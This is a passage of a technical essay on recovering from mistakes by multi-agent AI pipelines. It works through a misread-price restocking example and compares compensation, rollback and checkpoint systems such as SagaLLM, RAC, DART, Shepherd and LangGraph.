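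In their model, copying a value into a private variable also counts as an operation, and it doesn't commute with changing that value. An agent does this when it reads a price into its context. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the Planner or any other agent that read the price before the correction. The final state may still be correct, as the €6,000 reservation is, but only by numerical coincidence.

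Korth and colleagues also define a weaker standard, which requires only that the two final states stand in some chosen relation. For example, the company could require that a rule such as "orders stay within budget" or "no customer is waiting for goods that nobody has ordered" hold after the compensation if it would have held without the mistake. This is a more realistic aim for agents. But the theorems for this standard also place severe conditions on the dependent transactions, and Korth and colleagues concede that many practical transactions don't meet them. They suggest letting only transactions that meet the conditions read data that may need compensating later. Researchers have since proposed many other theories of compensation, but none has become standard, according to the survey *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*.

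### How reversible is an action?

Korth and colleagues leave out actions such as dispensing money or firing a missile, which no later transaction can reverse. Most of what an office agent does is harder to undo than a database entry but easier to undo than a missile launch. An action is reversible if undoing it leaves nothing behind that matters, reversible with some loss if undoing it takes money, time or goodwill, and irreversible if people can only respond to it.

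miclchen, in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, a blog post, suggests four questions for placing an action. How long does the chance to undo it last? Who sees it in the meantime? What does it set off? And what does undoing it cost? Gmail lets a user take back an email for 30 seconds, whereas a deleted Google Calendar event stays in the trash for 30 days. Someone can delete a Slack message after a minute, but a colleague may already have read it. An employer can withdraw a job offer, but at a high price in trust.

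The answers for the restocking pipeline might be:

| Action | Chance to undo | What may have happened meanwhile | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reserving €6,000 in the table | As long as the company keeps the table | Another agent refused a purchase for lack of money | Reversible |
| Ordering 5,000 units, on the first day | Free cancellation for a day | The supplier has started packing | Reversible |
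| The same order, after dispatch | Until the supplier's deadline for returns | The goods are on a lorry | Reversible at a cost |
| Telling customers that stock is coming | None, once they have read it | Customers have ordered the product | Irreversible |

The same order appears twice because its class changes over time, so a fixed label on the Buyer's tool would be wrong after the first day. The reservation can also become harder to reverse. If another agent refuses a purchase because the money seems to be gone, releasing the money later doesn't restore that purchase.

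miclchen would use the classes to decide what an agent may do alone. Cheap and reversible actions would go ahead, actions with some cost or exposure would wait in a queue for someone to review in batches, and purchases and other hard-to-reverse actions would need explicit approval. This would have given the company a chance to stop the order, but perhaps not a good one. By the Buyer's figures, 5,000 units cost €6,000, which is exactly the budget, so the request would have looked normal. miclchen estimates that someone could review 20 routine actions in two to five minutes. That is 6 to 15 seconds each, which is too little time to look up a price.

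### Cancelling the order and correcting the email

An hour after the mistake, the company first has to stop the Buyer and the Mailer from using the figure of 5,000 any further. Stopping website orders for the product is also sensible, since it limits how many customers rely on the message and is easy to reverse.

Next, the company asks the supplier about the order, using the order number it saved when the Buyer placed it. If the goods are still in the warehouse, the company can cancel the order and place a new one for 500 units, or ask the supplier to reduce the existing one. Reducing it is usually safer, because cancelling leaves the company briefly without an order, and the supplier might sell the stock to someone else or raise the price.

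If the goods have shipped, the company has to send back 4,500 units. If the supplier charges 10% for returns, the fee at €12.00 a unit is €5,400, nearly as much as the whole budget. Keeping some of the surplus and selling it slowly might be cheaper. An agent can work out the options, but which loss to accept is a business decision. Korth and colleagues give a similar example, in which a customer returns goods to a shop. The sale may have caused the shop to order more stock and add the customer to a mailing list. Whether the shop gives a refund or store credit, cancels the new stock, and takes the customer off the list depends on its policies, not on any database rule.

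The email needs a different kind of correction, because "stock is coming" is still true. Suppose 800 customers have each ordered one unit since reading it, and 500 units are on the way. The company needs to write only to the 300 customers whose orders the shipment won't cover. Writing to all 800 would needlessly worry the other 500.

The company should contact the supplier before writing to customers again, because what the email should say depends on the supplier's answer. If 1,000 units have already shipped and the company decides to keep them, everyone will get one and nobody needs a correction. A saga would email customers first, because it runs compensations in reverse order. That order suits compensations that remove something, such as cancelling a booking that relied on an earlier one, but a message that describes the outcome should wait until the outcome is known. The second email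 is as irreversible as the first, so a person should probably read it before it goes out.

### When the compensation goes wrong

The company may ask the supplier to reduce the order and then lose its connection before the reply arrives. It can't tell whether the supplier received the request, so it must be able to resend it. *The Saga Pattern*, a programming tutorial, therefore requires every compensation to be retryable and idempotent (running it several times has the same effect as running it once).

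That requirement can conflict with protecting other people's work. Suppose the company's table showed 200 units on order before the purchase. The Buyer added 5,000, and a colleague then added 50 for another order, so the table now shows 5,250 when it should show 750.

- Restoring the saved value of 200 would lose the colleague's 50 units as well as the 500 that the company still wants.
- Subtracting 4,500 gives 750 and keeps the colleague's units, but an accidental second subtraction gives −3,750.
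- Writing "750" is safe to repeat, unless somebody adds another order between the two attempts, in which case the repeat erases it.

Giving each subtraction a unique ID avoids both problems if the program that manages the table records which IDs it has already processed. The supplier's system would need to do the same for requests to change an order.

Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* warns that a compensation may not be able to simply replace the current state with the old one. Under a general rule from Korth and colleagues, the compensation restores an item's old value if the faulty transaction changed it and no dependent transaction did. It leaves alone any item that only dependent transactions changed. If the faulty transaction and dependent transactions both changed an item, the item should end up with the value that the dependent transactions' changes alone would have given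 it.

To follow this rule, the company has to save each old value before an agent overwrites it. The log should record the operation ("add 5,000") as well as the new total, or nobody will know later what to subtract. For effects outside the company, it has to save the supplier's order number and the exact text and recipients of every email.

Even then, the rule leaves some indirect effects in place. If another agent saw 5,250 units on order and decided not to buy from a second supplier, correcting the total to 750 won't make that agent reconsider. The company has to find such decisions through its record of who read the total.

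In Korth and colleagues' model, a compensation that has started must finish. Neither a user nor the database may abort it, and after a crash it should resume where it stopped. A database can enforce this on its own data, but the company can't force a supplier to accept a cancellation. If the supplier refuses or doesn't reply for a long time, retrying no longer helps, and the company needs a person who can phone the supplier and knows which compensations have already gone through.

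### SagaLLM

In an ordinary program, a developer can write these compensations in advance because the steps are known. An agent often chooses its next step only after seeing the result of the last one, so a developer would have to foresee every path it might take.

SagaLLM, Chang and Geng's system, uses language models for much of this work. After a person has approved a plan, models turn it into a workflow and create one agent to carry out each step and another to compensate for it. A separate validation agent with access to the whole history checks every output before the system commits it. If a check fails, a coordinator uses a dependency graph to find the affected steps, runs their compensations in reverse order and has that part of the work replanned. Unlike an ordinary saga, SagaLLM can react to a wrong output as well as to a failed step, but only if the validation agent detects the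 error.

In March 2025, Chang and Geng compared SagaLLM with Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1 on four planning problems from the REALM-Bench benchmark. In one, a family has to gather for Thanksgiving dinner at 6 p.m., but one member's flight is three hours late. Claude's revised plan left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive, cut half an hour from the time needed for the side dishes and moved dinner to 6:30. Claude had all of these rules in its context and still broke them, which is a good argument for a separate check. The example provides little evidence about compensation, though, because changing a schedule on paper doesn't require taking back a real action.

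### Robust Agent Compensation

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) object in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* that SagaLLM relies on language models for three tasks where a hallucination could do damage: writing the code that carries out the plan, choosing the operation that compensates for each tool call, and working out what inputs that operation needs.

Their own system, RAC, sits between an existing agent and its tools and logs every call. If a call fails, RAC proceeds as follows:

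1. If the error looks temporary, RAC waits and tries the call again.
2. If that doesn't work, a language model looks for another tool that could do the job.
3. If that fails too, RAC reads the log backwards and compensates for every completed call.
4. RAC adds a summary of what happened to the agent's context, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

Ordinary code determines when to compensate and in what order. To find a compensation, RAC first looks for pairs a developer has supplied, such as "book flight" and "cancel flight". These can be in the agent's settings or in the tool's description, so a tool's maker could define the pair once for everyone. If RAC finds no pair, it asks a language model.

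Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with agents built on LangGraph, a widely used framework, with and without instructions on how to recover. Most tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash. On five REALM-Bench problems whose descriptions mentioned the possible failures, nearly every run succeeded with every method, but RAC took 14 to 32 seconds and 9,000 to 33,000 tokens per problem, while SagaLLM took 106 to 646 seconds and 52,000 to 250,000 tokens.

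In simulated customer service, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in at least 97% of runs, but the benchmark also counts correctly handing the customer over to a person as a success. On the phone company's tasks, SagaLLM succeeded in 100% of runs but completed only 2% of the tasks itself. RAC completed 99% itself, using about three-quarters more tokens than SagaLLM.

Perera and colleagues also wrote three problems with failures that the description didn't mention. In the last one, an agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the other two. Of all the tests, this comes closest to undoing a purchase. The table shows the number of successful runs out of three, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with the more capable GPT-5.4:

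| Problem | LangGraph | LangGraph with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0; 0 | 3; 3 | 1; 1 | 3; 3 |
| A machine breaks down permanently | 0; 3 | 0; 3 | 2; 0 | 3; 3 |
| The third flight booking fails | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 1; 0 | 2; 0 |

SagaLLM often failed because it ran out of tokens or planning rounds. In a separate run of the permanent breakdown without those limits, it replanned ten times, used five million tokens and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. A loop like that would itself cause serious harm with a real supplier.

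The comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM. Perera and colleagues couldn't get its published code to work, received no reply from its authors, and repaired it themselves. Three runs per problem is also very few. (For one of the five easier problems, the paper gives RAC's result as three successes out of three in one table and one out of three in another.)

RAC's design can avoid the dependence that Perera and colleagues criticise, but most of their tests still have it. Unless they state otherwise, a language model chose RAC's compensations and inputs, just as in SagaLLM. They repeated seven of the REALM-Bench problems with pairs supplied by a person, and every run succeeded. They report no such test for the flight problem, where finding the right cancellation matters most. On that problem, RAC succeeded twice with one model and never with another. Perera and colleagues attribute such drops to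 hallucinations, which suggests that RAC, as they tested it, is still exposed to the problem it was meant to remove.

RAC's handling of missing compensations is more worrying for the restocking company. If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. It therefore treats sending an email, which can't be undone, the same way as looking up a price, which doesn't need undoing. Perera and colleagues point out that raising an error each time would interfere with harmless operations such as printing text, and they leave better solutions to later work. A developer could meanwhile sort the tools by hand into three lists: those with a compensation, those that need none and those that can't have one.

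RAC also compensates for everything the agent has done, so it would cancel the Bookkeeper's correct reservation along with the wrong order. No tool call failed in the restocking example, so RAC would have to react to an error in content instead. It can do this if a developer writes a prompt that describes what to look for, but a model might still not notice €1.20.

### STRATUS

A system can also block actions that can't be undone. STRATUS (Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a group of agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems. As miclchen describes it, the agents work in transactions. After each one, STRATUS checks whether the cloud system is in a better state than before, and rolls the transaction back if it isn't. If an agent proposes a destructive action that can't be reversed, such as deleting a database, STRATUS rejects it before it runs. The agent then has to find a reversible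 alternative or ask a person. miclchen reports that agents with these rules were significantly better at fixing cloud failures than agents without transactions.

This works well for a cloud system because problems quickly show up in measures such as error rates or response times. At the restocking company, nothing looks worse after the wrong order. The budget is exactly spent, and the supplier has confirmed. A before-and-after comparison would show an improvement, since the product is no longer out of stock. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud computing research, lists such rollback rules among the emerging practices for agents and notes that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, not from everyday operation.

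### The right to cancel

Compensation often fails because whoever discovers the mistake isn't allowed to correct it. The position paper *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an assistant agent helping someone rent a flat. The agent pays a holding deposit, and a letting agency's agent then demands the person's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly stops the process. The person's data is safe, but the deposit is gone, the application is incomplete, and the person gets only an error message.

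Agents can receive their permissions as capability tokens, digital passes that each allow a specific action, such as paying a deposit up to a set limit. An agent can hand a more restricted version of its token to another agent. Bhatia and Neuman argue that every token for an action with real consequences should also contain the compensating action and the authority to carry it out, because only the token goes with the work when it passes from one company to another. SagaLLM instead keeps its compensations in the workflow plan, which never included the letting agency's agent.

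In the restocking example, the Buyer's token might allow it to spend up to €6,000 with this supplier and to cancel or reduce the order until the supplier ships it. The spending limit alone would have stopped the order if the supplier had checked the true total of €60,000 against it. The right to cancel would help with mistakes that stay within the limit, such as ordering 500 units of the wrong product.

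Bhatia and Neuman argue that a token that carries the authority to cause a loss must also carry the remedy, in reply to the objection that compensation belongs in the workflow, not in permissions. They also respond to the objection that a person handling the rental without an agent would have lost the deposit too. A person, they say, could have negotiated or decided that the flat was worth handing over the data, whereas the monitor gave the user no such choice. They accept that no token can bring back a forfeited deposit. When a step is irreversible, they want the system to show the user what would be lost before it stops the process, and to let the user choose.

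Some practical difficulties remain. Many tokens are useful because the recipient can verify them without contacting anyone, which makes it hard to tell every holder that an action has been called off. The user may be asleep when the choice has to be made. Bhatia and Neuman also don't know who would be legally responsible for carrying out the remedy if one company's agent caused the failure and another company's agent had issued the token.

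A remedy written into a token in advance will also be fairly crude. "Cancel the order" is easy to specify, but the company needs "reduce it to 500 units", and nobody could have known that number before the mistake was discovered. The token can still be useful if it grants the right to change the order and leaves the details until later. That right needs limits, since an agent with faulty information could use it to cancel a good order.

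### Does cheap undo make people careless?

Bhatia and Neuman worry that good recovery could make developers less careful. Asking users to confirm every action annoys them and eventually teaches them to click "yes" without reading. If mistakes are easy to undo, developers may avoid asking by letting agents act on weaker evidence. Economists call this moral hazard, where people take more risks when somebody else bears the consequences. Bhatia and Neuman present this as a hypothesis that nobody has measured in multi-agent systems, and they still consider recovery necessary.

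Some of this behaviour would be reasonable. In the earlier example with a 20-second check and 30 seconds of undoing, acting early was faster unless more than 40% of outputs were faulty. If automatic compensation cuts the undoing to 2 seconds, the limit rises to 91%. A company can sensibly accept more mistakes if it bears all the consequences itself. The moral hazard arises because those 2 seconds don't include other people's time, such as that of the supplier's staff who have to repack the goods or the customers who receive a second email.

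Irreversible steps are a bigger concern. A developer who lowers the standard of evidence because most actions are easy to undo may also lower it for the Mailer, whose messages cannot be undone. Bhatia and Neuman therefore want the required confidence to depend mainly on how reversible each action is.

They also propose that every compensation should permanently lower the reputation of the agent that caused the failure, even if the undo worked perfectly. They compare this to aviation, where safety programmes record near misses. But a penalty could backfire if developers respond by compensating less often. It also has to fall on the agent at fault, which is often hard to identify from a log. For example, the company would cancel the Buyer's order, but the penalty should fall on the Reader, which made the mistake.

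## Can one agent be restored and rerun while later work stays in place?

Compensation deals with the supplier and the customers, but the company still needs to rerun the Reader to get a correct price. Ideally, it would restore only the Reader to a checkpoint from before the misreading, rerun it, and leave the other agents' work in place. Whether this is possible depends on what the Reader produces the second time and what the other agents have already done with its first answer.

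### Stored replies and new calls

Replaying the model's stored replies would only reproduce the €1.20 price, so correcting it takes a new call to the model. People often call both "replay". *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026) distinguishes seven claims the word can refer to, from having kept the same events in the same order to being able to carry out the recorded actions again. It points out that "deterministic replay" often means only that a run repeats when the model's outputs are held constant. This is enough for recovery from a crash.

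A company can also reuse stored replies for the early steps and make new calls for the rest. *AgentSPEX* (2026) describes a language for writing agent workflows. Its software can load a chosen number of steps from an earlier run and then run the remaining steps live. The company could keep the stored choice of supplier and call the model only from the Reader onwards.

After that point, the recording soon stops being useful. If the Planner receives €12.00, the log has no reply to that prompt, because the recorded prompt contained €1.20. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026), which tests alternative rules on recorded runs, counts a replay as supported only if the recorded outputs cover everything the alternative depends on.

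### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model calculates a probability for each token that could come next, and a program then picks one. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so identical prompts should give identical answers, but in practice they often don't.

The reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The order of addition changes the result, and a language model adds up long rows of numbers for every token.

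Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that the order usually varies because the size of the batch changes. A batch is the group of users' requests that a server processes together. The server's software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes, so the Reader's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The paper argues that the variation usually doesn't come from the graphics processor finishing its many simultaneous calculations in an unpredictable order, as many people assume, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor gives exactly the same result each time.

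The differences are tiny and often have no effect. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that they are negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. When two tokens are almost tied, a small shift can swap them, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on the new choice. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), this particularly affects reasoning models, because a rounding difference near the start can lead to a different chain of thought. The number and type of processors also matter, as does the number format. With BF16, a common format that keeps fewer digits than FP16, the probability of the top token varied several times as much.

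A rerun is therefore an unreliable way to correct the price. If the page's layout makes the model almost certain of €1.20, the model will probably return €1.20 again. The Mailer's wording will probably change, even though nothing was wrong with it, because many phrases are about equally likely.

### What deterministic inference costs

The operator of a model can remove this variation by making the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the open-source program SGLang adopted this method using code published by Thinking Machines Lab. In tests of 50 trials with Qwen3-8B, the normal version produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic version produced only one in every test.

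The setting was also slower, by an average of 34.35% on the two fastest variants. Thinking Machines Lab had reported a 61.5% slowdown for its own first version. LMSYS recommended the setting mainly for debugging and experiments that others need to reproduce. In September 2025, it didn't yet work with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) still describes serving frameworks as having "begun to adopt" such methods.

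Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem on its own. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random choice of tokens but not the rounding that occurs when their probabilities are calculated.

For the restocking company, deterministic inference is probably not worth making every call take a third longer. Stored replies already reproduce past calls at almost no cost. If the Reader were called again, determinism would make it repeat its mistake unless somebody changed the prompt. Determinism would help with comparisons, though. If the company reran the Mailer with the corrected quantity and the text changed, it would know the quantity had caused the change.

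### Shepherd's reversible history

*Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets one agent inspect, copy and rewind another agent's run. The system records every model call, tool call and change to the agent's files as a commit in a history modelled on Git, the version-control system programmers use for code. Each action has one entry for what the agent is about to do and another for what happened, so a supervising agent can read the first entry and stop the action before the agent carries it out.

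Shepherd sorts effects into three tiers:

- It can undo **reversible** effects, such as changes to files in the agent's own workspace, by itself.
- It undoes **compensable** effects, such as database writes, by running a compensation that the user has supplied.
- It can only record **irreversible** effects. These include emails and also model calls, since nobody can take back a request that the model has already answered.

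A fork copies the agent together with its files and running programs, so they stay consistent with each other. Forking is fast because Shepherd stores only what changes after the fork. It took 134 to 143 milliseconds whether the agent's software environment was 42 megabytes or 5.8 gigabytes. The standard command in Docker, a widely used system for packaging such environments, took 658 to 725 milliseconds, and a full copy of the largest environment took 53 seconds. Returning to an earlier state took about as long as forking, and the restored files matched that state in all 12 checks.

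Yu and colleagues used this to rerun only part of a workflow. Given a proposed change, such as a new instruction for one agent, their optimiser finds the first recorded event that the change would affect, forks the run there and executes only the rest. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the improved workflows solved 51.0% of the test problems, compared with 30.7% for the original workflow and 48.7% and 40.0% for those from two other optimisers. The share of computation that the optimiser could reuse rose from about 1% at the start to over 60%. How much it can reuse depends on where the change falls. A change that affects every step requires a complete rerun, and correcting a misread price near the start of a purchase would require rerunning almost all of it.

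In another experiment, a supervisor watched pairs of agents that were each adding a feature to the same program. Both features worked in 28.8% of cases without a supervisor and in 54.7% with Claude Opus 4.7 as the supervisor. A single agent that added both features reached 57.2% but took somewhat longer. The supervisor could discard an agent's work, but it mostly sent advice, so the improvement is better evidence for supervision than for rollback.

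Shepherd also comes with a formal proof, which covers a small mathematical model of the history. The proof doesn't cover ordinary runs, the file system or retries.

At the restocking company, Shepherd could rewind the purchase to before the misreading and clear €1.20 from every agent's context. That would also undo correct work done later in the same branch, and the emails would stay sent. *L3M* (2026) describes a similar limit in another system for running agents, where rewinding restores files from a journal but can't undo a web request.

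### Requests that change after a restore

Unique IDs help a service recognise accidental repeats, but *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that this protection can fail when an agent is restored to a checkpoint. The agent writes a new request instead of resending the old one. The new request may differ slightly, for instance in its ID, so the duplicate check treats it as separate. A restored Buyer could order the same goods twice, and both orders would look normal.

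An ordinary program could assign the IDs instead and keep them outside the state the company restores. This would stop accidental repeats, but some later orders may be new. If the corrected Buyer asked for 500 units under the first order's ID, the supplier's system might return the old confirmation, and the Buyer would record an order that doesn't exist.

Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible action and having a language model compare each new request after a restore with the logged actions. If a request has the same purpose as a logged action, the system gives the agent the stored response without repeating the action. If the amount or recipient is different, the system blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch. They haven't built or tested this, and they acknowledge that the model could misjudge a request.

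### DART

Even if no request goes out twice, restoring a single agent can leave other work without a basis. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant. Its first subtask looks up three people's calendars and proposes meeting times. Its second picks one and sends the invitations. The first subtask then turns out to have used an outdated copy of the calendars.

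The software allows the system to restore the first subtask and run it again. But the assistant sent the invitations based on the old list, and the time they give may not be on the new one. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish between whether a system can mechanically restore a state and whether the restored state fits the work that remains.

DART is a program that runs beside an agent and decides whether to allow such a restore. The agent must follow an explicit map of states and permitted steps. When something fails, DART first identifies the subtask instance by the kind of subtask, the item it concerns and a repetition number. The number distinguishes the original work from later repetitions when an agent returns to it. In one test, leaving out the number produced two matching instances, and restoring the older one would have erased a corrected entry for Friday.

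DART then considers points in that instance that a person has approved as possible places to resume. A point b in instance I is a recoverable boundary if it meets four conditions:

Recoverable(b, I) ⇔ Decidable ∧ Closed ∧ Separable ∧ Controllable

| Condition | Requirement | Example of a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decidable | The point belongs to exactly one identifiable instance | Two searches for a Friday slot have the same label |
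| Closed | The subtask has finished a complete piece of work that others can use | The assistant is still waiting for someone to choose a time |
| Separable | Resuming there repeats only this instance | The restore would also reopen the planning of another meeting |
| Controllable | The rules for external effects allow going back past that point | An invitation has gone out that nobody can withdraw |

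DART saves a checkpoint when an instance starts and another when the instance reaches an approved commit point. It may also save a checkpoint when the instance ends, but it normally doesn't restore that one. Tying each checkpoint to an instance keeps DART from accidentally restoring the whole task.

Before using a checkpoint, DART applies the committed-consumer rule. Let W(P) be everything that instance P may write and R(Q) everything that instance Q may read. If

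W(P) ∩ R(Q) ≠ ∅

then Q counts as a consumer of P's output. If Q has committed, DART doesn't allow P to go back. From the checkpoints that pass this test and the rules for external effects, it selects the latest. If there are none, it blocks the local restore and reruns the whole task.

Yang and colleagues prove that without such a rule, a system that restores P, leaves Q in place and does nothing else about Q can't guarantee a valid result. The proof assumes that Q's result depends on P's output, but DART only checks whether Q may have read that output. If the Bookkeeper had been the only agent to read the price, restoring the Reader would have been harmless, because the reservation is €6,000 at either price. DART would still have blocked the restore. Yang and colleagues accept some unnecessary blocks to be cautious.

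### How DART performed

The most relevant tests involve failures that occur after part of the work has committed. The table shows the median number of steps that each method repeated:

| Domain | Rerun the whole task | Restore a broad earlier state | Restore the start of the failed subtask | Restore DART's certified checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation | 18 | 4 | Failed | 1 |
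| Scheduling | 29 | Not tested | Failed | 1 |
| Diagnosis | 16.5 | 5 | Failed | 2 |

In scheduling, the certified checkpoint also reduced the median recovery time from 34.7 to 1.1 seconds. Yang and colleagues repeated their main scheduling case with five families of language models and found the same pattern. In navigation and diagnosis, however, restoring a broad earlier state also worked every time and repeated only three more steps than DART. For ordinary failures, DART repeated as many steps as the simpler local methods.

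The main scheduling case also differs from the calendar example. Its label suggests that the agent submitted the schedule and then failed to display it. A checkpoint taken after the submission let the agent repeat only the display. The schedule was correct and nobody had to withdraw anything, so the test shows that DART can avoid unnecessary work after a commit, but not that it can correct an error others have used.

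A separate comparison used LangGraph, an agent framework with its own functions for saving and resuming a run. In the scheduling cases with committed work, restoring with those functions had a success rate of 0.00, compared with 1.00 for DART. Rerunning the whole task also scored 1.00 but repeated a median of 25.5 steps. Yang and colleagues built the LangGraph version themselves, and it succeeded every time in navigation and with all five model families in another scheduling test. The 0.00 result therefore shows that the built-in restore can fail completely, but not how often it would fail in normal use.

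In a demonstration much closer to the calendar example, a second time slot and the finished schedule had both used the value of a first slot before someone asked DART to roll that slot back. DART rejected the request. With the committed-consumer rule switched off, DART restored the first slot and discarded the other two results. A LangGraph-style restore invalidated the same two.

Yang and colleagues also audited 47 of DART's decisions across five domains. DART had allowed 35 recoveries, none of which they judged unsafe. DART had blocked the other 12, seven because of external effects and five because of committed consumers, and all 12 would have been unsafe to force through.

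The checks found no unsafe recoveries among the 35, which is encouraging, but even if these were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 8%. Only 14 of the recoveries came from the three domains where a language model ran the agent. The checks were automatic and followed specifications the researchers had approved beforehand. No independent reviewers judged the results.

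The researchers also injected failures only where the system could observe them, as a timeout, a tool error or a missing input, and they explicitly exclude silent errors. Yet the outdated calendar in their own example would normally cause a silent error, because it produces a plausible list of times and no error message. Something else would have to discover the problem and report it to DART.

People also have to approve the boundaries. In the one timed session, an author who hadn't written the original software took 27 minutes to approve them for scheduling, which is reasonable for a process that runs every day. But an agent that plans as it goes gives people nothing to approve in advance.

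### Is rerunning the whole task always safe?

Rerunning the whole task can be unsafe once the invitations are out. The rerun might choose Thursday instead of Tuesday and send three more invitations, so everyone would have two meetings in their calendar. It also leaves the first invitations tied to an abandoned history, which the committed-consumer rule is supposed to prevent. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe a whole-task rerun as always safe but wasteful, which is why DART falls back on it.

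The tests may not have detected this. Whole-task reruns scored 1.00 in all three domains, even after work had committed. But for scheduling and navigation, the audit compared only the final result and the earlier completed work. It checked lasting effects, such as a repair an agent had carried out, only in the other three domains. A duplicate submission in a scheduling test might therefore not have counted as a failure.

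A whole-task rerun is safe if the task has had no external effects, or if someone has first compensated for all of them. It can also be safe if the receiving service detects repeated requests, but it may miss a repeat if the restored agent words its request differently, as a corrected agent should. Bhatia and Neuman also warn against naively repeating actions after a restore. When DART blocks a restore because of an external effect, it would be better to stop and show a person which external effects have already happened. The wrong invitations would remain until that person acted, but nobody would receive a second set.

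### When someone finds the wrong price an hour later

In the restocking pipeline, no tool failed and no input was missing, so DART would have nothing to respond to. Suppose an employee reports the price as an invalid output:

1. DART identifies the instance in which the Reader looked up this product.
2. The checkpoint from after the lookup contains €1.20, so only the one from before it would help.
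3. The Planner and the Bookkeeper have read the price and committed, so DART blocks the restore.
4. DART falls back on rerunning the whole purchase. If the price is right this time, the Buyer orders another 500 units, and the Mailer writes to the customers again.

DART is right to block the restore, because restoring only the Reader would leave an order for 5,000 units alongside a price that doesn't justify it. But the block doesn't repair anything, and the same will happen whenever other agents have used an output and committed to it, as they usually have when someone discovers an error late.

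DART might also restore the wrong agent. Suppose the supplier had rejected the order because it exceeded the company's credit. That failure is observable, but it occurs at the Buyer. DART could restore the Buyer's latest checkpoint and repeat a single step, and the Buyer would try to order 5,000 units again. None of the four conditions requires the figures in a checkpoint to be correct.

The proof behind the committed-consumer rule allows a system, instead of blocking, to compensate for the later work, mark it as invalid, or roll it back together with the faulty output. DART does none of these, but its list of committed consumers would be a good starting point for a repair. The company could create a fork like Shepherd's, block all external actions there, and use selective re-execution with the correct price, keeping the stored replies of agents whose inputs hadn't changed. It could then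 compensate only for the order and, where necessary, the emails.

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested such a repair. The company could ignore harmless changes in wording by comparing only quantities, amounts and recipients.

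## What can deployed agent systems undo today?

Today, a company that discovers the wrong price has to work with the checkpoints in its agent software. The recorded €1.20 had five effects: the Planner's figure of 5,000 units, the Bookkeeper's reservation, the Reporter's report, the Buyer's order and the Mailer's messages. Whether the software can undo an effect depends on where the effect is and which tool the agent used.

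### LangGraph

In LangGraph, a workflow is a graph whose nodes are pieces of code that can call a model or a tool. LangGraph saves a checkpoint of the graph's state after each super-step, a round in which all the nodes due at that point run. The state could include the price and the quantity, but it doesn't include the supplier's order book, or the budget table if the company keeps that in a separate database.

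A developer can return to a checkpoint in two ways. A replay runs everything after the checkpoint again, while a fork changes the saved state first. A fork looks ideal for the wrong price, because the company can take the checkpoint from just after the Reader's step, replace €1.20 with €12.00 and continue from there. The Reader doesn't run again, so it can't repeat its mistake. But LangChain warns that model calls and requests to outside services after the checkpoint happen again, possibly with different results. The new branch would go like this:

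1. The Planner calculates 500 units.
2. The Bookkeeper reserves €6,000. If it adds a row instead of replacing the old one, the table now shows €12,000.
3. The Buyer orders 500 units, so 5,500 are on their way.
4. The Mailer writes to the customers a second time.

The fork only stops agents in the new branch from reading the Planner's old figure, which stays in the unchanged original history. The old reservation, report, order and messages remain. DART's developers used LangGraph's restore functions in the scheduling test where no restore after committed work succeeded.

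A developer can reduce the danger by putting an interrupt, a pause that waits for a person, before the Buyer. Interrupts trigger again during a replay or fork, so someone would have to approve the second order and could deal with the first one beforehand. The company also needs a checkpoint in the right place. If the agents form a subgraph (a graph inside a larger one) with the default settings, the main graph treats all their work as a single step, and the company can only go back to the point before the Reader started.

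LangGraph handles an interrupted run better. If the Buyer and the Mailer run in the same super-step and only the Mailer fails, LangGraph keeps the Buyer's result and doesn't rerun the Buyer when the run resumes. LangChain also tells developers to wrap calls with side effects in "tasks". LangGraph stores the tasks' results and reuses them when it resumes that run.

A crash can still erase the record of an order. Even in the most durable of the three storage modes that LangChain describes for the JavaScript version, later steps can start before a checkpoint reaches storage, so the Buyer could place an order that no surviving checkpoint contains. This is the output commit problem again. To get the protection of pessimistic logging, a company has to write each order to its own storage before sending it.

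### Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI

Coding agents work mainly on files. Suppose the company runs the restocking pipeline in a coding agent and keeps the budget table and the report as files in a project folder. The agent contacts the supplier and the email service through shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system.

Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt, and the user can restore the files, the conversation or both. Anthropic states that this covers changes made with Claude Code's file-editing tools, but not those made by commands in the Bash shell. If an employee typed a single instruction to restock the product, the only checkpoint would date from before the Reader began.

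Restoring only the files leaves the €1.20 figure in the conversation, where the agent may use it again. Developers who build agents with Anthropic's software kit have to watch for this because, according to Anthropic, the kit's rewind function restores files but leaves the conversation unchanged.

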